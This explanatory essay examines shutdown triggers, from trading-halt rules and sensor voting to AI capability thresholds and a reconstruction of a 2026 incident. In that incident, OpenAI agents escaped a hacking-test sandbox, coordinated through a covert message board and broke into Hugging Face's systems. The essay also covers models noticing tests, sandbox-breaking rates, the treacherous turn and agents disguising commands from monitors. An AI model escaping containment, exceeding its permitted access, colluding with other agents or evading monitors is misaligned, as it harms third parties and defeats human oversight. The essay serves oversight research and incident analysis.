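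NYSE Arca itself called the limits too narrow. Its proposal for wider ones appears in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015).

| Last price | Limit on 24 August 2015 | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| $25 or less | 5% | 10% |
| over $25, up to $50 | 2% | 5% |
| over $50 | 1% | 3% |

The market-wide halt did not trigger, partly because the S&P 500 index it relied on was out of date. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and the official index used Friday's closing prices for them. The index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold, although SPY had fallen more than 7%. A 15-minute halt might not have helped much, since SPY recovered within minutes.

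Exchanges later changed several rules. One amendment corrected the starting price for bands when a share had no opening trade. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75%. Since November 2017, other venues have had to wait for the listing exchange to hold a reopening auction, and the permitted price range widens each time that auction is extended. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the system permanent. By then the exchanges could report stable reopenings, but there had been no morning like 24 August since the changes.

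The same order narrowed the bands for the first 15 minutes of trading, to prevent trades at mistaken prices. Based on historical data, this could quadruple the number of pauses in shares at the open, but the exchanges expected traders to adapt. In 2025 there were 1,823 pauses in those 15 minutes, about seven a day.

Out-of-date prices are also a concern for overnight trading, which US exchanges expect to start on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes a proposal to base price bands on both the official close and a later evening trade, in case news has made the close misleading.

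### Voting among sensors

A common remedy for false trips is to install three sensors and stop only if at least two call for it. If each one gives a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so together is:

3p² − 2p³

The same formula gives the chance that at least two sensors miss a real danger. The table applies it to the company's million sessions, assuming a single detector catches 90% of dangerous sessions.

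| Design | False stops a day | Dangerous sessions caught | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 0.9% |
| Two of three, fully independent | 3 | 9.7 of 10 | 76% |
| Two of three, with a tenth of false alarms shared by all three | 102 | 9.7 of 10 | 9% |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the detectors making mistakes independently. Three detectors built from the same AI model, or trained on the same examples, would probably share many of their mistakes.

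Little Barford's steam turbine shut down despite having three speed sensors, because their readings differed by more than the control system allowed. Nobody established why, but Ofgem's preliminary view was that the lightning fault had disturbed the readings. Designers have to decide whether the system should keep running when no two sensors agree, which risks a missed trip, or shut down, which risks a false one.

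Voting costs some speed as well. If three sensors would respond after 5, 10 and 40 milliseconds, the vote is complete at 10.

### Slow down first, stop later

A graded response starts with a mild restriction and stops the system only if the danger persists. American share trading, for example, pauses only after a 15-second "limit state" in which trading can continue within the price band. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, of which only about 11% became pauses.

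A mild step, such as slowing a session down, can have a lower threshold than a full stop because it is less disruptive. Suppose a full stop is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1%. If slowing the session causes a tenth as much disruption and prevents half as much harm, it is worthwhile above about 0.2%.

Restricting a system while the trigger waits only works if the restricted system is safe enough in the meantime. A payments agent that spends $500 a second would spend $7,500 in 15 seconds, or $750 if it were restricted to $50 a second. But if one action could do all the damage, slowing the agent would only delay the damage.

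### Pauses that people can undo

A trigger can also pause a system automatically and let a person decide afterwards whether to restart it. A needless stop then lasts only until someone restarts the system. CME's five-second pause in 2010 ended automatically, so a false trip would have done very little harm.

The British power cut shows what happens when a stop is hard to undo. Protection systems on 29 trains shut them down when the grid frequency fell below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart some of them, but 22 stayed locked until a technician arrived, long after the frequency had recovered. Railways cancelled 371 services and cut short or partly cancelled 220 more. Ofgem reported that a software update would let the trains reset automatically.

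Automatic resets are less suitable when the fault may be inside the machine. A boiler that shuts down because of low water stays locked out so that someone has to find the cause. Ofgem criticised the grid operator for letting Hornsea 1 and Little Barford reconnect without adequate steps to find out why they had failed.

Human review also has limited capacity. At five minutes each, 1,000 false stops a day would take about 83 hours to review, the daily work of ten or eleven full-time reviewers. If one disturbance paused 100,000 sessions at once, the backlog would be more than 8,000 hours. Some pauses also do damage that reviewers can't undo, for example when a session stops halfway through a transfer that has to finish.

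### Testing with sudden steps

A trigger can pass a test with a slow drift and still be too slow for a shock. Suppose the compressor's temperature sensor has a time constant of 30 seconds, meaning that it covers about 63% of a sudden change in that time. During a steady rise, its reading eventually trails the true temperature by:

lag = rate of change × time constant

At 1°C per minute the lag is only 0.5°C, so the alarm sounds almost exactly at 80°C. At 40°C per minute, the gas is already at about 96°C when the alarm sounds, which leaves 35 seconds before the design limit instead of 60. An automatic trip that needs 45 seconds would be too late.

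A step test would reveal this. If an engineer moves the sensor from 62°C to 100°C, its reading takes about 19 seconds to pass 80°C. The test should also include slow drifts, because a trigger that responds only to rapid changes would pass every step test and miss gradual overheating. It should continue until the system is safe, because a valve can stick even if the alarm sounds on time.

Hornsea 1 shows why the size and setting of the step matter. Its operator, Ørsted, had found in earlier modelling that the voltage controls might perform poorly at the wind farm's full planned output of 1,200 MW. It had scheduled a software update for 13 August. The failure happened on 9 August at 799 MW, where the simulations had predicted no such problem. The grid operator had relied heavily on the wind farm's own certification that it met the rules.

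A test of one device cannot show what happens when thousands respond together. Each British relay could have passed its test by disconnecting its generator at 0.125 hertz per second. Finding the danger required simulating the whole grid with all its relays, but the grid operator lacked reliable data on how the small generators would behave. Even after the power cut, the operator could only estimate how many had disconnected.

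## Would a dangerous AI system give gradual warning?

A new AI model may be able to do harm that earlier models could not, or a model already in use may start to behave badly. Tests can give warning of new capabilities, although recent models have improved in steps large enough to use up a modest safety buffer. Bad behaviour is harder to predict, because a capable system might behave well until it could gain by behaving badly, leaving no gradual decline to measure beforehand.

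### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies specify in advance which capabilities would make a model too risky without extra protection. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical skills make and use weapons of mass destruction. To test for this, evaluators can have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

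Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model could reach one between two rounds of testing, so the company's first framework, from May 2024, relied on early-warning evaluations. A model should start to pass these before it reaches the critical level. The company aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model passed, the company would draw up a response plan.

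OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. Its April 2025 framework defined the Critical level for AI self-improvement by a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator was an AI agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator was a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A shutdown trigger based on the lagging indicator would respond only after months of progress at that rate.

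Crossing a threshold usually leads to restrictions rather than a shutdown. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI released both models with its strongest safeguards so far and tightened its internal security.

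It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, because METR had just estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra saying that the threshold already looked crossed.

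Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what biology test result would have crossed the next biological threshold. These triggers depend partly on the judgment of the company they restrict, unlike a boiler's cut-off, which has a limit that anyone can check.

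### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months, a company tests for it every three months, and it needs one month to respond. A model could reach the alarm level just after a test, so the capability could grow for four months before the response is complete:

buffer = 2^((months between tests + months to respond) ÷ doubling time)

buffer = 2^((3 + 1) ÷ 4) = 2

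The alarm level can therefore be at most half the dangerous level. The buffer grows quickly if progress speeds up.

| Doubling time | Buffer with tests every 3 months | Buffer with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 | 4 |

METR's best-known measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, task length doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The buffer for tests every three months would have needed to grow from about 1.6 to 2.5.

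If METR's later estimate of a twofold acceleration applied to a capability that used to double every four months, the buffer would have to be 4. It would have to be about 2.5 at the low end of METR's range and about 8 at the high end.

Measurement error can matter even more than growth. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test set, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. If tasks of 24 hours were dangerous and the alarm were set at 12, the central estimate would only just trigger it, although the true figure might be far above 24. To allow for both growth and an equally large error, the alarm would have to be set at about 2 hours, which GPT-5 had already passed. Harder test tasks would narrow the range and allow a higher alarm level.

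The formula also assumes steady growth between tests, but Lee reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. A single new model can therefore use up a twofold buffer on the day it is finished, so the test has to come before people start relying on the model.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic wants Congress to make all the leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. A company that takes a month to respond to a bad result could do so within a 60-day wait but not within a 14-day one. Tech Trenches, which is critical of Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it follows its rule.

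A shutdown trigger also needs a larger buffer when reports arrive late. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation on 15 July. With a doubling time of two months, acting on month-old information requires about 1.4 times the usual buffer.

### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, scores stayed close to chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a shutdown trigger that relies on such forecasts could miss a dangerous ability.

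Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores zero if only a perfect answer counts. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match.

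A 2026 cybersecurity test shows why the dispute matters for triggers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. If every step had the same independent chance of success, small improvements per step would produce a leap in the chance of completing the whole attack.

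| Success per step | One attempt completes all 32 | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99.9% |

If an attacker needs all 32 steps, the danger appears suddenly even though the underlying skill grows gradually. At an 80% success rate per step, a trigger based on completed attacks would detect almost nothing, but one based on individual steps could already fire. Evaluators can therefore use Schaeffer's argument to get earlier warning, provided they know which steps the harm would require.

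### What recent models show

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss to limit the pace of development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. A company would go past each agreed limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

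In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf. He agrees that loss (lower is better) can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his comparison of loss with a general capability index.

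| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index rose from 130 to 140. A trigger based only on loss would have missed most of this progress.

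Loss can also start to change much faster without a jump. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it previously did in three and a half years, so a forecast based on the old line would soon have been badly wrong. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact but doubts it, and notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text.

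Researchers disagree about whether the recent change in Anthropic's capability index was a jump or an acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support only a jump with no acceleration, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. An outside observer would therefore have recognised the acceleration later than the company could.

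These data favour a trigger that uses several capability measures, recalculates its buffer as progress speeds up, and leaves room for an improvement as large as the biggest one a single new model has brought. Kaplan proposes combining capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before internal use.

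### Tripwires and the treacherous turn

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, normally stay fixed between updates. A change in its behaviour therefore usually comes from a new version, a new tool or a new situation, rather than from wear, as in a bearing. A shutdown trigger may have no gradual deterioration to detect.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires, which are tests that shut an AI system down if they find signs of dangerous activity. The system may not know about the tests. One example is a fake internet connection that leads to a shutdown switch. A system that tries to use the connection reveals its willingness to escape before it has a real opportunity to do so.

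Bostrom also described a reason tripwires might fail, which he called the treacherous turn. Suppose a system has aims its developers would not accept. While it is weak, misbehaving would lead them to correct it or switch it off, so it cooperates. Once it is strong enough to achieve its aims despite them, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. A more capable system may even look safer while it is still cooperating, because it is better at working out what the developers want to see.

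If a dangerous system passes every test until it acts dangerously, its results up to that point are the same as those of a safe system. The detection delay of any statistical trigger depends on how much information each reading gives about whether the system is dangerous. Here that amount is zero, so more tests of the same kind would not help.

A less extreme version would still distort the signal a trigger relies on. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other sessions. If it suspects a test in 20% of sessions in real use, it misbehaves in 4% of all those sessions.

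| Test runs in which the model suspects a test | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% |
| 96% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 100% | none | 4% |

If each generation of models were better than the last at recognising tests, test results would improve steadily while the models remained just as dangerous in use.

### Do models notice tests?

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are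 weakening faster than the researchers expected.

Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence if the model considers in 96% of runs that it might be in a test, because only 4% of runs remain to show what it does when the thought does not arise. The 96% figure does not show that the model believed it was in a test, that it behaved differently as a result, or that it had aims to hide. A careful system might consider the possibility and act as it would anyway.

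*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic's report gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse.

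In an OpenAI study, all six models tested respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real programming sessions, the opposite of what Bostrom's argument suggests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found differences of 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real sessions.

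The models often misjudged what the test was about. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took the warning for a malicious instruction that they should resist. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models. The match between tests and real sessions was approximate, and these results don't rule out a model that correctly guesses what is being tested and hides what it would otherwise do.

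Test awareness also makes the apparent progress between recent Claude models harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models.

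The audit figures suggest that test awareness explains only a small part of this fall. Between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the share of transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice rose from 35% to 43%, so the remaining share fell from 65% to 57%. Even if awareness had prevented all misbehaviour in the transcripts where it shaped a choice, the increase would have lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 21% to about 18%. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different tests and the audits may have missed some awareness.

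Whatever the cause, the rate fell almost sevenfold between one version and the next. If it can fall that far in a single release, the designers of a shutdown trigger can't assume that it would rise slowly.

### The case for early, clumsy failures

Many people expect warning shots, which are failures serious enough to get attention but small enough to survive. A successful treacherous turn requires a system to recognise every test, judge correctly when it can win, and never act too soon. A system would probably acquire these abilities at different times and make mistakes while any of them was still imperfect.

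Heavy use makes such mistakes hard to avoid. If a model runs a million sessions a day and gives itself away in one session in a million, it has about a 0.1% chance of going a week without a slip. To have a 90% chance, it could slip in no more than about one in 66 million sessions.

Developers also have enough data to notice gradual changes in the misbehaviour they can detect. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its internal agents. That is at least 21,000 blocks. Random variation in a count that large is under 1%, so a 10% rise would stand out. OpenAI cautions that changes in users and tasks make comparisons over time harder, and that monitors miss some misbehaviour.

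AI systems have already had clumsy failures. In July 2026, the same month as the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI responded to this warning and stopped routinely allowing internet access in these tests.

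In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Believing it was in a test did not make the model behave well, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think the situation is simulated.

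Early failures give less warning if developers remove the signs of a problem without removing its cause. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that cheating is becoming either rarer or harder to detect. To find out which, developers would need to keep some tests out of training.

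The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a way to track early failures, based on methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level depends mainly on where and how often these appear.

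| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, with harm on a large scale |

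The Institute for Security and Technology argues that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. In its *Q&A* (2026), co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that a model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and later act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. She adds that people often dismiss such behaviour in real use as "glitches".

The scheme works best if failures spread in that order. The institute says all seven indicators have already appeared in both research and real use, which would put the world at level 2 or above. But a system that hid its aims well could leave the level unchanged until it acted. The levels also serve only as an alarm and do not trigger a shutdown.

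Co-author Ritika Verma says that problems can still be reversed at level 3, but that the ability to change course may start to break down at level 4. A binding restriction would therefore have to start at level 3 or earlier, when some of the incidents that trigger it may turn out to be harmless glitches.

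## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about stopping in time?

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but no rule required it to stop the agents in response. Once the agents could run commands on one of that other company's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of servers.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass. An unreleased research model did most of this,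 and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

### Warnings from May to July

Agents in the sandbox could fetch software from an internal package server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and left their own, so the server became an unintended message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time, but OpenAI did not stop the runs.

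On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. Staff may have expected a hacking test to set off security alerts.

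The agents' heavy use of the package server brought it down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they had used. It then rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days before the shutdown.

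| Date | Signal | Response | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | No stop | about 6 weeks |
| 27 June | Alert about network scanning | Investigation, but the run continues | 14 days |
| 4–5 July | Outage and signs of administrator access | Server offline and rebuilt, tests resume on 7 July | 6 days |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None until 19 July | 3 days |

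OpenAI later found a more gradual signal in its training records. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in ways their tasks did not allow. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A trigger that gave more weight to serious cases might therefore have fired, though one that counted every unauthorised message equally would have registered little change.

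### The break-in

The repair held for about two days. Three attempts to reach the internet failed on 6 July, but shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC) an agent got through by another route. Agents set up a new message board that afternoon.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board from about 1,200 agents by the end of 13 July, or roughly one every six seconds. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, so a trigger could have fired at the first message. But it would have had to recognise the messages, which the agents had written in an unusual form.

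On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face already exposed on the internet. At 4:38 am on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal secrets, and at 4:07 pm they ran their first commands there. Over the next two days they collected more credentials, joined the company's private network and copied source code. According to Hugging Face's technical account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the test.

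Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The daily totals below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date | Actions | Average gap | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 2:28 am | 3,779 | 21 seconds | leaving the sandbox and setting up a base outside it |
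| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds | looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds | entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds | using stolen credentials |
| 13 July, to 2:14 pm | 1,130 | 45 seconds | copying data and removing traces |

The number of actions fell by 70% on the day before the break-in. A forecasting trigger that extrapolated this trend would have predicted that the danger was receding. Failed attempts might have been a better signal. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so a trigger that counted failures could have fired before the agents found something that worked.

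Hugging Face was also slow to act on warnings and stop the attack. Several of its security tools registered the attack as it happened, but noze reports that the company did not connect the signals or raise their priority as it should have. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The break-in began on a Saturday, and the company cut off the agents' access on the Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

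The attack had already slowed by then, partly for reasons unknown outside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not say why.

### From the alert to the last shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

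At 12:03 pm on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. The break-in at Hugging Face had not set off any alarm at OpenAI, and this alert came only once agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 pm, and by 20 July OpenAI had blocked new ones.

OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used them, and that OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days before members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

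The block on 20 July came:

- 23 days after the June alert
- 12 days after agents reached the internet on 8 July
- 7 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

Each delay is one day shorter if it ends with the first stops on 19 July.

Even the response on 19 July left the agents time to do damage. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, they read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

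Stopping the test did not stop every copy of the research model. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use. If the safe state means that no version of the model is running, reaching it took ten days from the first stops. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company.

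### An alarm without a stop

The main failure was that OpenAI's alarms were not connected to a shutdown. After the June alert and the July outage, no rule required people to stop the tests or keep them stopped, so they had to decide what to do. Knight Capital's staff were in a similar position in 2012.

There was also a period with no alarm. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default, according to a journalist's report quoted by Mowshowitz in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

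OpenAI's staff would probably have stopped the runs in time to prevent the break-in if they had acted on an early signal. The table is based on three possible alert times, with responders beginning to stop the runs five and a half hours after the alert, as they did on 19 July.

| Alert | Stopping begins | What the agents would already have |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 12:06 am: agents reach the internet | 5:40 am | internet access, but nothing from inside Hugging Face |
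| 11 July, 4:38 am: a server reveals secrets | 10:12 am | working credentials for Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July, 4:07 pm: agents run their first commands | 9:41 pm | control of several servers and keys to the private network and source code |

An alert at the first internet access would have left almost three days to spare. By the afternoon of 11 July, the same response would have been too slow to prevent serious damage. It could still have limited the damage, because the agents did not use the credential that gave them administrator access to several clusters until 10:43 pm, about an hour after the stops would have begun.

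OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for alerts from its reasoning monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the pace of 11 July, agents would take about 320 actions in that hour.

The rule also changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have needed to show that the alert was false. They could not have done so, because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing. However, the June alert came from a network security tool, and OpenAI does not say whether the 30-minute rule covers alerts from such tools. The rule also depends on people following it. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically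 if nobody answers an alert, and says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems.

### Would OpenAI's safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A blog post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they should have. The stronger wording seems fair for 27 June, when responders had already found agents communicating in an unauthorised way. A rule that would stop a test after every network alert is harder to judge, because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

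OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time for a response like the one on 19 July. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, they had an advantage that no monitor would have had in July. Much of the early research on ecological collapse had a similar weakness. OpenAI does not give a false alarm rate for the monitors.

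OpenAI has more direct evidence on the safeguards it gives customers. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. These preliminary results from the company's own experiments suggest that the safeguards would make a similar incident in a public product less likely.

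They are less useful for the next hacking test. A safeguard that blocks all hacking would also block the test, so OpenAI would need one that allows attacks on the assigned target and stops attacks on anything else. Hugging Face ran into a related problem during its investigation, when it asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

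Monitors also need records that agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, but the reviewers did not check the claims in its report.

### What might a stop in June have prevented?

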